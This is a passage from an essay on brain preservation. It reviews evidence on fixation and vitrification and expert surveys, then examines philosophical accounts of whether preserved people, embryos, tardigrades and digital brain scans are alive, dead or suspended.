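Delay before preservation damages the brain in two ways. Cells begin to break down, and blood vessels become harder to perfuse as clots form and small vessels fail to reopen, which doctors call the no-reflow phenomenon. Poor perfusion makes the decay worse, because tissue that fixative doesn't reach keeps breaking down. If technicians vitrify the brain without fixing it, tissue that cryoprotectant doesn't reach will freeze. One region may therefore be well preserved while another a centimetre away is ruined, and the person might keep her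 skill at the piano but lose her memories of childhood.

A team at the bedside can reduce the delay to a few minutes. The team restarts circulation, cools the body and gives drugs against clotting and swelling. An anticoagulant such as heparin works better if the patient receives it before her heart stops, because it prevents clots more reliably than it removes them. But many patients die unexpectedly or alone, and a coroner may order an autopsy that cuts up the brain. Cryonics organisations have traditionally accepted even these cases. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues describe an ethos of "no patient left behind", which comes from a reluctance to decide today how much damage is too much. The policy is humane, but it means that being in storage is poor evidence that much of the person remains.

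Dementia and strokes destroy some people's brain tissue before they die, and nobody can preserve what is already gone. But a person who cannot recall something may still have the memory. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues mention patients with apparently severe damage who have moments of lucidity. Their memories may have been intact but inaccessible.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, researchers used a refined form of ASC to preserve whole pig brains under nearly realistic end-of-life conditions, and the structure was remarkably well preserved. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the researchers suggest doctors could use the protocol after a physician-assisted death if perfusion began quickly enough. Pigs are a reasonable model, although a healthy pig has better blood vessels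 than most people dying at eighty. Even if the method works equally well in people, it will help only those who can choose when they die and live where the law allows it.

### Fixed brains in fluid

Perfusion is unreliable in a body that has been dead for hours, so some brain banks skip it. They remove the brain and put it in a tub of formaldehyde solution, which soaks in from the surface. Pathologists have stored brains like this for generations. The method costs little and needs no liquid nitrogen, and McKenzie and colleagues reproduce an image of human cortex with intact neurons after 25 years in fixative. But the fixative reaches the deepest parts of the brain last, and they keep decaying until it does.

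The brain's chemistry also keeps changing in the tub. After years of storage, the antibodies that biologists use to label particular proteins no longer bind to them. Often this is because more chemical bonds have formed and covered the site where the antibody attaches, so the protein may still be there. Some fats and small molecules, however, wash out.

Garrood and colleagues tried to slow these changes by soaking fixed brains in cryoprotectant and keeping them in an ordinary laboratory freezer at −20 °C. Their cryoprotectant, a mixture of ethylene glycol and sugar, stays liquid at that temperature, whereas the one used in ASC turns to glass. If the freezer breaks down, the mixture can preserve the brains at room temperature.

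The researchers tracked three human brains as they soaked in cryoprotectant for nine months. The brains came from people who had died 46 to 117 hours before fixation. The cryoprotectant entered the grey matter, which contains most of the synapses, faster than the white matter, which is mainly long insulated fibres. The researchers opened one brain after it had spent two months in the freezer, and found it firm, easy to cut and free of visible ice.

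The researchers used samples from two dogs to test whether the procedure damages fine structure. They allowed only three days for the final soak of the first dog's samples. The grey matter was well preserved, but the white matter was full of holes where ice had pushed the tissue aside. These were up to ten micrometres across, many times the width of a synapse. For the second dog, they used a slower and gentler protocol, and no ice holes appeared. Two of the researchers then scored 166 electron microscope images from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) without knowing which samples had been frozen. The six frozen samples averaged 2.10 and the six kept in fixative averaged 2.54, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

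The result supports the modest claim that a short stay in the freezer adds little damage to tissue that is already well fixed, if the cryoprotectant has time to soak in. All twelve samples in the second test came from one dog, whose brain the team began to perfuse about twenty minutes after death. Garrood and colleagues did not examine the human brains with an electron microscope, which they call the obvious next step. Those brains had gone 46 hours or more without blood flow, so they are unlikely to look as good as the dog's.

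### Vitrified tissue that worked again

All these methods aim to preserve structure, and the researchers who use them do not expect the tissue to work again. A team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany has shown that unfixed brain tissue sometimes can. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, from adult mice, both in thin slices and with the whole brain still in place. According to FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026), they cooled the tissue to −130 °C, and after thawing it produced spontaneous electrical signals. The synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after repeated stimulation that most neuroscientists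 regard as part of how animals learn.

This is the best evidence so far that adult brain tissue can survive a complete halt at very low temperature, but it does not show that any memory survived. Long-term potentiation after thawing shows that the synapses can still change, but a stored memory depends on the strengths they had before vitrification. Testing whether memories survive would require comparing those strengths before and after vitrification, or teaching a mouse something and testing it afterwards, for which the mouse would have to be alive.

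The recovery was also brief. The researchers called it "near-physiological" in their 2025 preprint, whose abstract appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2025), but described it as "short-term recovery" in the abstract of the published paper. Alexander German, who led the work, explains in BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* why a whole brain is much harder than a slice. Cryoprotectant can enter a slice from every side, but in an intact brain it has to cross the blood-brain barrier on the way in and out. A large organ may also warm unevenly, which can make it crack or form ice. A human brain is roughly three thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, so these problems will be much worse in people.

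### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Nobody can yet test a preserved brain for memories, so the only broad evidence on whether they survive is expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists on this question in 2024 and published the results as *What are memories made of*. They received 312 responses, 33 from researchers on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and 279 from people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so there is no particular reason to think that cryonics enthusiasts were more likely to respond.

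The neuroscientists who responded estimated the probability that a laboratory animal's brain, preserved by ASC under ideal conditions and without mistakes, "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 per cent, but this is a poor summary of opinion because the answers clustered around two peaks, one near 10 per cent and the other near 75. The engram researchers were less optimistic, with a median of 30 per cent against 50 for the others, but in such a small group the difference could easily be due to chance.

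Decoding "at least some" memories is much less than recovering a person, so Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors also asked whether someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the builders had the preserved brain and recordings of neural activity from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they also had recordings from the same animal while it was alive.

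That increase is awkward for anyone who hopes to be revived from structure alone. It suggests that many neuroscientists think an individual's brain does something that could not be inferred from its preserved structure, at least by someone with only other brains for comparison. Almost nobody in storage left detailed recordings of their neurons. A defender of preservation can reply that a neuron's behavior must depend on its molecules, so recordings would only make the structure easier to read. This is probably right in principle, but it assumes that fixation leaves all the relevant molecules in a readable state.

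Doctors were more sceptical. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. The researchers described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies show a brain intact down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that her brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind her long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. On the simpler question of whether preservation could plausibly lead to revival, 28 per cent called it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

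Respondents were more willing to allow the practice than to believe it would work. About 71 per cent would allow doctors to prescribe heparin to a dying patient who wanted preservation. For a patient who had chosen assisted dying, 44 per cent would allow the procedure to begin once she was unconscious but before her heart stopped, and 29 per cent were opposed.

These medians summarise guesses that nobody has checked, so they are not measured chances of survival. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues invite that reading when they compare 25.5 per cent with the 22 per cent of patients who live to reach a hospital ward after resuscitation outside hospital, a figure researchers obtained by counting survivors. They do acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Few physicians also have special knowledge of how the brain stores memories. Physicians who said they were more familiar with preservation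 gave somewhat higher estimates, which could mean that the evidence is persuasive or that enthusiasts read more about it. Among the neuroscientists, self-reported expertise in preservation made no difference to the estimates.

Both questions also leave out the most doubtful step, since they ask respondents to assume that the preservation went well. Suppose that a patient has a one in four chance of a preservation as good as the one in the physicians' question, and that a worse one would be useless. Using the physicians' median estimate, the chance that her information survives would then be about 6 per cent. That figure does not account for the risk that her storage fails or that people never develop the technology to revive her. The surveys show that neuroscientists do not dismiss the idea as a fringe belief and that the field has no agreed answer, but they cannot establish which of the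 two groups of neuroscientists is right.

The same three authors conducted both surveys, and all of them have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience, whose brain bank supplied the human brains for the freezer study, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote *The Future Loves You*, which argues for preservation. They published the full questionnaires, but they chose the questions, and a question that begins with a flawless preservation is likely to yield a higher number than one that begins with an ordinary death.

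### Warming, repair and readout

The preservation method determines what revival would require. If a team vitrifies Ruth's brain without chemically fixing it, most of her proteins keep their natural form. A future method might do so little damage that the brain would start working again when doctors warmed it, as the mouse hippocampus did. Present methods are far from achieving this for a whole human brain.

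If the team uses ASC, warming alone cannot revive Ruth, because the fixed channels in her neurons cannot open and close. The remaining options are molecular repair and emulation, and supporters of ASC mostly have emulation in mind. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* says the method offers at least some hope of revival "via mind uploading", which is another name for emulation.

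Fixation currently gives the best evidence that the wiring survives, but it rules out biological revival. Vitrification alone leaves biological revival possible, but the evidence that it preserves the wiring of whole brains is weaker. By Merkle's criterion only the information counts, so a person who accepts it should choose whichever method loses less, which at present is probably ASC. Someone who doubts that an emulation would be her has a reason to choose vitrification alone, despite the greater risk to her wiring.

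### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

The two methods also have to be tested differently. If an animal is vitrified without fixation and is small enough to survive, researchers can warm it and observe its behavior. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments on roundworms in which signs of long-term memory persisted through cryopreservation. A fixed brain will never produce behavior, so researchers can only test fixation by finding a memory in the brain's structure.

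Nobody had read a memory from a preserved brain by June 2025, when *What are memories made of* appeared. The closest result it describes is a computer model of a fruit fly's brain, built from electron microscope images of preserved slices, that partly reproduced how flies feed. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, so the model gives no information about what that particular fly had learned. Biologists can read a gene because they know which three-letter sequences of DNA stand for which building blocks of a protein. Neuroscientists broadly agree that synapses matter for memory, but they have not found an equivalent code for reading memories from them.

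To test whether memories survive preservation, researchers could teach each of forty mice the way through one of two mazes, preserve the brains by ASC, and give the scans to someone who does not know which mouse learned which maze. Guessing would match about twenty mice to the right maze. If the person matched thirty-five, at least a little of what the mice had learned would have survived in a readable form. A score of twenty would settle much less, because the memories might be lost or might be stored in a code that nobody yet understands.

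## Suspended animation as a state between life and death

Biologists know many organisms that stop and later start again, which makes it less strange to call a human being neither alive nor dead. A tardigrade, an eight-legged animal with a lobed brain, is usually less than half a millimetre long. It dries out when its surroundings do, can stay dry for years, and becomes active again when it gets wet. In 1959 the biochemist David Keilin named this state cryptobiosis and defined it as one in which an organism shows no visible signs of life and its metabolism has become hardly measurable or has reversibly stopped. Human embryos frozen in fertility clinics are in the same state. These organisms make better test cases than Ruth because nobody doubts that they can come back.

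### Stopped or only slowed

If a dry tardigrade's metabolism is only running very slowly, the animal is alive and there is no puzzle. *Life's mechanism* (2020) takes this view of tardigrades in frozen Antarctic moss and of bacteria in permafrost. In the late 1850s, the learned societies and newspapers of Paris were already split between "resurrectionists", who thought that life stopped completely in a dried animal, and "anti-resurrectionists", who thought that it only slowed down. According to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), the city's Société de Biologie wrote a lengthy report on the question in 1860.

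Later evidence suggests that metabolism stops completely, at least in some cases. In *What it is to die*, the philosopher Cody Gilmore cites a test in which biologists feed an organism radioactive glucose and look for the carbon dioxide it would give off if it were metabolising. The test can detect metabolism at a ten-thousandth of the normal rate, but has found none in dried roundworms. In *When do things die?*, Gilmore adds a calculation by the biologist James Clegg that dried animals can contain too little water to wet the proteins in their cells, and metabolism can't run unless those proteins are wet. Gilmore also describes experiments from the early 1950s in which Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to less than a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and revived them about two hours later. A very slow metabolism might escape the glucose test, but it is hard to see what chemistry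 an animal could control at that temperature.

### Gilmore's paradox

Gilmore imagines a dry tardigrade called Grady, whose metabolism has stopped and who will be active again in a few months. Three statements are tempting:

1. Grady is not alive, because it is not feeding, growing, moving or metabolising.
2. Grady is not dead, because it is hardly damaged and will live again.
3. Everything is either alive or dead.

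These claims cannot all be true, and someone has rejected each of them. According to Gilmore, Steven Luper thinks that organisms in cryptobiosis are still alive, and Jack Wilson thinks that they are dead. A larger group thinks that they are neither alive nor dead, including Clegg, Gilmore himself and the philosophers Fred Feldman, Michael Wreen, Ingmar Persson, Christopher Belshaw and David DeGrazia.

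A thing is dead only if it has died. This undermines the best argument for Wilson's answer, which is that "dead" simply means "not alive". A toaster, for example, is not alive, but nobody would call it dead. Gilmore imagines scientists who build an atom-for-atom copy of a dead bacterium. The copy is not dead, because it has never lived, although no examination could tell it apart from the original. "Alive" and "dead" are therefore like "red" and "green", which exclude each other but don't cover every case.

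Someone who agrees with Wilson could reply that anything that has once been alive must afterwards be either alive or dead. This rule wouldn't apply to toasters, which were never alive, but it would mean that every frozen embryo is dead and that a technician who thaws one brings it back to life. Grady would also be dead, even with all its organs intact, and a drop of water would revive it. These results are implausible because bringing back the dead should be harder than thawing an embryo or adding water.

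Luper thinks that to be alive is to be capable of the activities typical of life, whether or not they are going on. Keilin came close to this view when he concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, that the life of an organism in cryptobiosis amounts to the structure that supports its chemistry. Luper's view has the great advantage of keeping death simple, because to die is just to stop being alive. Its main drawback is that a thing could count as alive for ten thousand years while nothing happened in it.

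Gilmore objects that to be alive is to be living, and that living seems to be like breathing, digesting and photosynthesising. A plant in a dark cupboard can photosynthesise but is not photosynthesising, and in the same way Grady can live but is not living. Gilmore admits that this argument is far from conclusive. It is easy to resist because some biological words do describe capacities. For example, a hen can be fertile on a day when she lays no egg. The analogy will persuade only people who already think that "alive" is more like "digesting" than like "fertile".

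Gilmore argues that Grady is neither alive nor dead. Grady is not alive because it is not metabolising, and none of the processes that might count as living can go on without metabolism. But its body is intact and will work again in water without repair, so it is not dead either. The step from "not metabolising" to "not alive" is the doubtful one, and Luper would reject it. No experiment can settle the matter, since the two sides agree about the chemistry.

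The choice between Luper's and Gilmore's views matters less than one might expect. Gilmore points out that taking organs from a patient in cryptobiosis would presumably be as wrong as taking them from a living patient. If so, what matters morally is whether the patient is dead, and Luper and Gilmore agree that the patient is not.

### Ceasing to live without dying

If Grady is neither alive nor dead, then ceasing to be alive and dying, which people normally treat as one event, must be two, as Feldman concluded in 1992. Suppose that Greta, another of Gilmore's tardigrades, dries out in March, revives in May and is killed by a falling rock in July. On Feldman's view, Greta stops being alive in both March and July but dies only in July. An amoeba also stops being alive when it splits into two new ones, but it leaves no corpse, and Feldman follows the philosopher Jay Rosenberg in denying that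 it has died.

Feldman tentatively proposed that an organism dies when changes inside it make it physically impossible for it ever to live again. This differs from ceasing to live for good, because a tardigrade that dries out in March and is shattered in July, before it has revived, stops living for good in March but dies in July. The changes must be inside the organism because outside events can make revival impossible before death. If a boulder is falling towards a dry tardigrade and nothing can now save it, the tardigrade is still not dead until the boulder lands.

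Gilmore thinks Feldman's proposal makes dying too hard. He describes a frozen bacterium whose chromosome breaks into several pieces. Before the damage, it would have resumed normal activity if someone had thawed it. Now it would decompose, so it seems to have died when the chromosome broke. But sufficiently advanced machines could presumably put the pieces back together without violating any law of physics, in which case the proposal implies that the bacterium has not died. The same might be true of most bodies in a morgue, and even of Lenin, though Gilmore takes it as obvious that Lenin died in 1924.

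This challenges Merkle as well as Feldman, since Merkle's criterion also depends on what the laws of physics allow. A defender of Merkle would probably accept that a recent arrival in the morgue is not yet dead, because the criterion was meant to have that result, though it is far from the ordinary use of the word "dead".

Gilmore instead adopts Persson's view that an organism dies when it loses the capacity to live. He compares Grady to a car that is switched off, and the damaged bacterium to one that has broken down. Switching off a car does not break it, and a mechanic can often repair a broken one. On this account, a dead organism might live again, but it would first need repair or a great deal of luck.

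He does not fully define the capacity to live, but he argues that it must depend on the organism's own condition and not on the available technology. Suppose Gilmore falls into an icy lake in 2020, his great-grandfather fell into it in 1920, and both bodies reach exactly the same state. Only modern equipment can restart them. If the available technology mattered, the great-grandfather would have died in the lake and Gilmore would not have, even though their bodies were in the same state.

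The capacity to live is also vague. A historian might say a well-preserved antique gun is capable of firing, while a safety instructor might say the same gun is not, because nobody has cocked it. Gilmore concedes that he cannot say exactly how robust an organism's capacity to live has to be. This vagueness matters little for tardigrades but a good deal for people in storage, whose condition may be anywhere from slightly damaged to ruined.

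### Repaired but not yet warmed

Feldman also defined a thing as dead if it died at some earlier time and has not been alive since. In Gilmore's counterexample, an animal dies of old age and begins to decay. Scientists freeze the remains and slowly put the molecules back roughly where they were just before the animal died. The body is now exactly like that of a second animal, which entered cryptobiosis in the normal way, and nobody has warmed either of them.

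The second animal is not dead, because it only needs thawing. The first animal is still dead by Feldman's definition, even though no difference between the two bodies would affect what happens when they thaw. Gilmore therefore changes the definition so that a thing is dead only if it died and has not since regained the capacity to live. Under this definition, the repaired animal stops being dead when the scientists finish their work, while it is still frozen.

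Some philosophers would say that the repaired animal is only a copy, because they think an animal ceases to exist when it dies and nothing can come back into existence. Gilmore replies that the repaired animal consists of the same matter in nearly the same arrangement, and that its state was caused by the original animal's state. This reply is reasonable when the body has stayed in one piece.

If Gilmore is right, Ruth could change from dead to suspended during storage. This would happen if she could no longer be restarted when the team vitrified her, and two hundred years later molecular machines repaired her whole body without warming it. She would be dead until the repair and suspended after it, and she would stay suspended if nobody ever warmed her.

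### Two senses of "dead"

Some of the disagreement about Grady is only about words. Max More (1994), in *The Terminus of the Self*, a defence of the view that cryonics patients are not dead, distinguishes two senses of "dead". A driver who says "my car is dead" may mean only that it does not run, perhaps because it needs a new spark plug. A car flattened by a crusher is dead in a stronger sense, because nobody could ever make that car run again. More keeps the word "death" for a loss of function that no possible technology could reverse. Grady is dead only in the weaker sense, so Wilson and Feldman could both be right if Wilson means only that Grady is not functioning.

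The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) draws a similar distinction for "alive". An organism is viable if it has the capacity for vital activities, and vital if it is using that capacity. A frozen embryo is viable but not vital. The article recommends calling anything viable alive, so that dying can still be defined as the loss of life. It accepts that one could instead reserve "alive" for organisms that are both viable and vital, in which case the embryo would be neither alive nor dead.

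In *Notes to The Definition of Death*, which accompany another article in the same encyclopedia, DeGrazia (2021) instead thinks that a living human body put into frozen suspended animation would seem neither alive nor dead. The two articles label such cases differently, but this need not reflect a disagreement about any fact.

More's distinction does not settle whether the bacterium with the broken chromosome is dead. It is not functioning and cannot resume, but somebody might mend it. Gilmore says it has died, but it is not dead in More's strong sense. More describes a damaged car that its manufacturer expects to know how to repair in a month. He grants that the car has lost the capacity to run but denies that it is dead, because it can regain that capacity. He calls people in a comparable condition "deanimate". They have stopped functioning and will decay until they die unless somebody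 intervenes.

More and Gilmore could still agree about a patient's prospects, because death in Gilmore's sense may be reversible, while death in More's strong sense is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of coming back. Reviving an organism means restarting one that still has the capacity to live, while restoring its life means giving back a capacity it had lost. Thawing an embryo is revival. Mending the bacterium would be restoration, which the encyclopedia article describes as bringing a creature back from the dead.

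### Bodies that only need warming

When surgeons cool a patient until her brain's electrical activity stops and later warm her, nobody says that she died and came back to life. Her cells still use a little energy in the cold, so she is probably alive as an organism even on Gilmore's view. But she has stopped completely as a person, because she is not thinking or feeling and temporarily cannot.

The cooled patient would not survive if the surgeons stopped treating her. Gilmore quotes a suggestion by the philosopher David Hershenov that human beings are dead once their organs cannot resume working without outside intervention. Taken strictly, this might count her as dead, which is too harsh. A dried tardigrade also needs water from outside to revive. Giving an intact body the conditions in which it works is different from repairing a body that would not work in any conditions. Warmth is one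 such condition, and so, arguably, is a machine that circulates her blood until her heart can take over.

Unlike a person in suspended animation, a brain-dead patient on a ventilator has no unused capacity to think, though her heart beats and her wounds heal. Gilmore concludes that she is not in a state between life and death, because her body is already doing everything it can. She is either alive or dead, but his account does not determine which.

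The frozen embryo is the clearest case of suspension. It has stopped more completely than the cooled patient, and it needs only thawing and a womb to resume developing. Freezing may injure it slightly, but its cells can repair small injuries once they are active again. If freezing has injured it so badly that it would fall apart on thawing, it has already died in the freezer, though the clinic will not find out until it thaws the embryo. A freezer may therefore contain both suspended and dead embryos, all stored in the same way.

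The embryo also shows that suspension need not involve memory. It has no personality to preserve, so Merkle's criterion does not apply. It counts as suspended because of what its cells can do. People care about an adult's cells mainly because of the mind they support, but one can be preserved without the other.

### People who need repair

If vitrification worked so well that a whole person would start up again on warming, as the slices of mouse hippocampus did, a frozen person would be in the same position as the embryo. DeGrazia's remark fits this case well, because he is speaking of people who are alive when the freezing begins. Ruth would be a slightly harder case, since she would still have cancer when she woke. But someone who can wake and then needs a cure is ill, and it would be odd to call her dead while she is frozen because of that illness.

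The people now in storage, however, have brains damaged by delay and by the procedure itself. *The Third State* argues that such people are neither alive nor dead, but concedes that nobody could simply restart them and that they will need massive repair. If someone warmed them today, they would decompose, as the damaged bacterium would. By Gilmore's account they are dead. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, they would have to count as unviable and therefore dead as well. Future doctors could at most restore their lives.

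On Feldman's proposal, whether these patients are dead depends on whether the laws of physics permit their repair. If they do, the patients are not dead, however hard the repair would be. More would agree, provided that enough information survives. He calls such people "biostatic", meaning that they are deanimate and somebody has halted their decay. So a patient with a well-preserved brain is suspended according to More and dead according to Gilmore, even if both expect future doctors to succeed.

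Gilmore has the stronger argument about the word "suspended". People call a tardigrade suspended because it is ready to resume living, and a body that others must first rebuild molecule by molecule is not. More can fairly answer that a loose wire hardly makes a car broken, and that needing a little repair should not make a suspended patient dead. A sensible rule is to call a patient suspended only if her own cells could repair the damage after warming. Some cases will be borderline, but nobody now in storage is known to be close to meeting this standard.

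More also worries that people who use the word "dead" too early will bury or burn someone they could have saved. This is a good reason to be careful with the body, but a weaker reason to change the definition of death, since Gilmore also allows that the dead might return, and anyone who accepts this already has a reason to keep the body.

### Fixed brains

A brain preserved by ASC is further from working again than one vitrified without fixation, because fixation locks its proteins in place. Gilmore holds that the capacity to live disappears when the fixative takes effect, long before anyone cools the brain. If machines could one day undo the fixation, the tissue might work again, and the patient's life would be restored. Feldman's proposal would then imply that the patient had never died.

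The disagreement is about more than words if preservation begins while an unconscious patient's heart is still beating, as some physicians would allow in assisted dying. By Gilmore's account, the fixative would kill her. Because More counts chemical fixation as a form of biostasis, he would say it prevents her death. A doctor deciding whether to start the pump, or a prosecutor deciding whether to charge the doctor, cannot settle the question by giving "dead" two meanings.

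More's answer depends on his view of what a person is. He thinks that Ruth continues as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits links her earlier and later selves, and that this chain can survive a period in which only the information exists. Someone who accepts this can call a fixed brain suspended, but in a different sense from a suspended tardigrade, whose body can start living again. The fixed brain contains a description of Ruth that others might use to make her live again, and if they use it to build an emulation, no part of the original brain will function again.

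The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a device that separates a man into atoms, stores them and later puts them back as they were. According to the article, he does not exist while his atoms are in storage, and if he comes back at all, he comes back from the dead. The case for continued existence is stronger for a fixed brain, whose parts were never separated, and weaker for a scanned brain, whose original parts are gone.

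The cooled patient and the healthy frozen embryo therefore count as suspended on both Luper's and Gilmore's accounts, and so would a person whom doctors could revive just by warming her. Today's vitrified patients count as suspended only if a possible technology for repairing them is enough, as Feldman's proposal and More's account allow. If Ruth's brain is fixed, she counts as suspended only if machines could one day free its proteins or if she is fundamentally the information it contains. Someone who holds that she is the information has little reason to insist on keeping the brain, since a sufficiently detailed scan would hold the same information.

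## Whether a digital record can be a person in suspension

Suppose technicians scan Ruth's preserved brain into a file, which destroys the brain. The file contains everything about the brain that mattered to her memory and character, but nobody ever runs it. Her status has not changed by Merkle's criterion, because the same information exists before and after the scan. Yet many people who would call the preserved brain suspended would hesitate to say the same of the file. Unlike the brain, which once did her thinking, the file has never thought anything and only describes an organ that did.

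More hesitates a little himself. He calls a person who exists only as stored information "inactivate" and says that she is neither alive nor dead, but further from life than someone whose brain is in storage. He says this partly because the brain is still her normal embodiment, though a motionless one, and partly because people will probably learn to revive a preserved brain before they learn to turn a file back into a person. The second reason does not fit brains preserved by ASC, whose supporters mostly expect to revive people by scanning their brains, which would make the file a step closer to running than the brain. How much the first reason matters depends on what a person is.

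### Whether a running emulation would be Ruth

On organism-based theories, Ruth is an animal, and nobody can turn an animal into a file. *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, by the philosopher Eric Olson, derives this from the more general claim that no material thing can survive losing all of its matter at once, though a body can exchange all its matter gradually. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, and the same is true of people if they consist of matter.

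Theories that identify Ruth with her body or her brain lead to the same result. They also suggest the scan might be what kills her, since she could have been suspended in the fixed brain until the blade cut it. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

On psychological theories of identity such as More's, an emulation could be Ruth, at least if nobody makes a second emulation, because its memories and character would come from hers.

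A more drastic view would rule out every kind of revival. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that any temporary shutdown of brain activity permanently ends the conscious experience. If he is right, whoever wakes up in Ruth's repaired brain is a new person, just as an emulation would be. But the same would be true of patients whose brain activity stops when they are cooled for surgery, and hardly anyone believes that a different person wakes up afterwards.

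Some people think that a person would survive having their brain replaced bit by bit with electronic parts, but not having it scanned and copied. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects that distinction. The dispute makes little difference to Ruth, because gradual replacement requires the remaining tissue to keep working alongside the new parts, and her brain tissue has stopped working.

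If a running emulation would not be Ruth, her file is a record of someone dead, however detailed it is. Running it would create a new woman who wrongly believed that she had lived Ruth's life. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson asks whether uploading might still be just as good for someone's interests. He doubts it in his earlier essay, where he imagines kidnappers who scan him harmlessly and then let him choose whether they torture him or the emulation. He says he would have them torture the emulation, even if he were completely selfish. This is persuasive when the original is still there to be tortured, but less so for Ruth, who has no other future. Even if running the emulation were just as good for Ruth's interests, the file would not be Ruth.

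### From the pattern to the person

Suppose instead that a running emulation would be Ruth. She might already exist in the file, in suspension, or she might not exist until somebody runs the file and brings her back.

More prefers the first description. He argues that if a break in consciousness meant death and replacement, patients who wake from comas would have died too. But a patient in a coma has a living brain throughout, so the comparison supports the claim for a preserved brain more than for a file. He also warns that people who think of the inactivate as dead will treat their records like ashes. That mistake would be just as terrible if the file were only the means of bringing Ruth back.

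The case for saying that she is in the file can be put as a short argument:

1. A mind depends on a pattern, whatever material the pattern is in.
2. The file holds Ruth's pattern.
3. So Ruth persists in the file.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* calls the first premise the patternism hypothesis. The foundation supports it by pointing out that the body constantly makes imperfect copies of its own molecules, and that a cochlear implant can take over a small part of a deaf person's nervous system. Because both examples involve working systems, they are some evidence that Ruth's pattern could go on working in silicon, but little evidence about an inactive pattern.

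The word "holds" in the second premise is ambiguous. Ruth's brain holds the pattern because its parts are arranged that way. The magnetic spots on a disk are arranged differently and represent her synapses only under some system of coding. A defender of the argument can grant this and say that a coded pattern is enough. That claim can be tested on other things that people store as information.

The most encouraging comparison is with a musical score, because a Haydn quartet survives a year in which nobody plays it. But the quartet does not do anything while it is being played. The players tire and the performance slows down, while the work stays the same and can be played in Vienna and Tokyo at once. Olson makes a similar point about patterns. Every copy of *Moby-Dick* in the original English has the same pattern of words, and that pattern cannot fall asleep or wake up. Ruth did both every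 day, so she was more like a performance than like the work, and a score does not contain a performance. A suspended performance would be four players stopped in the middle of a bar with their bows on the strings, and a preserved brain is much more like that than a digital record is.

A genome in a database may be enough to make an animal, but it is not an animal in suspension. A frog whose genome was sequenced before it died is still dead, even if a laboratory could grow another from the sequence. Someone who believes a digital record can be a person in suspension can fairly reply that the second frog would only be like a twin, because a genome leaves out everything that happened to the first. James Hughes, in *The Future of Death*, describes a fictional legal code by the novelist James Halperin that makes the same distinction by giving fewer rights to people whose DNA alone survives than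 to people whose brain tissue may have survived.

A more complete record is a harder test. Suppose a database lists the position of every molecule in one dried tardigrade, and then somebody crushes the tardigrade. Philosophers disagree about whether the dried animal was alive, dead or neither, but there was an animal in the dish, and it is hard to believe that the animal is now in the database. Anyone who thinks Ruth's case is different has to explain why, presumably by saying that she is fundamentally a mind.

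A program saved to disk is the best example for someone who thinks a digital record can be a person in suspension. When a laptop sleeps, its memory chips keep the state of every open program. When it hibernates, it copies that state to the disk and cuts the power to the chips. Suppose that Ruth had already spent a year running as an emulation. Pausing the machine would keep her state in the hardware that had been running her, just as preservation keeps a person's state in the brain. Hibernation would leave only a record. Someone who accepts that the emulation was Ruth will find it hard to believe that she was suspended while the chips had power and ceased to exist when they lost it.

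But people treat a laptop's sleep and hibernation modes alike because they get their work back either way, and they have never had to decide whether the session existed overnight. Ruth's scan is also more like photographs of a laptop's chips than a hibernating laptop, because engineers would still have to work out the software from the photographs. This difference doesn't matter under Merkle's criterion, since the photographs might contain the same information.

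The argument therefore needs the further premise that Ruth *is* a pattern and does not merely have one. In a passage More quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that if a person is the organisation of information that controls her body, she could be "stored indefinitely as sheer information". Olson's objection that patterns cannot change is a serious problem for this view.

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading may be the theory that people extend through time as a railway line extends through space. On this theory, Ruth consists of her childhood, her middle age and so on, and a later period of activity in a computer might also be part of her, so she could survive a complete change of matter. But the stored file only connects the periods before and after the gap in her mental life. It is the means of bringing her back rather than a period of her life. Storage in a brain could leave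 the same gap, but there a defender can at least point to an organ of hers that lasts through it.

### Three files

Suppose a company keeps three identical files of Ruth in three cities. It would be strange to say that three people are in suspension. Computers routinely copy files to guard against faults or to move them, and delete old copies, so on that view ordinary maintenance would create and kill people every night. If Ruth is a pattern, one person is in three places, just as one *Moby-Dick* is in three libraries. If the files are only a means of bringing her back, none of them contains a person.

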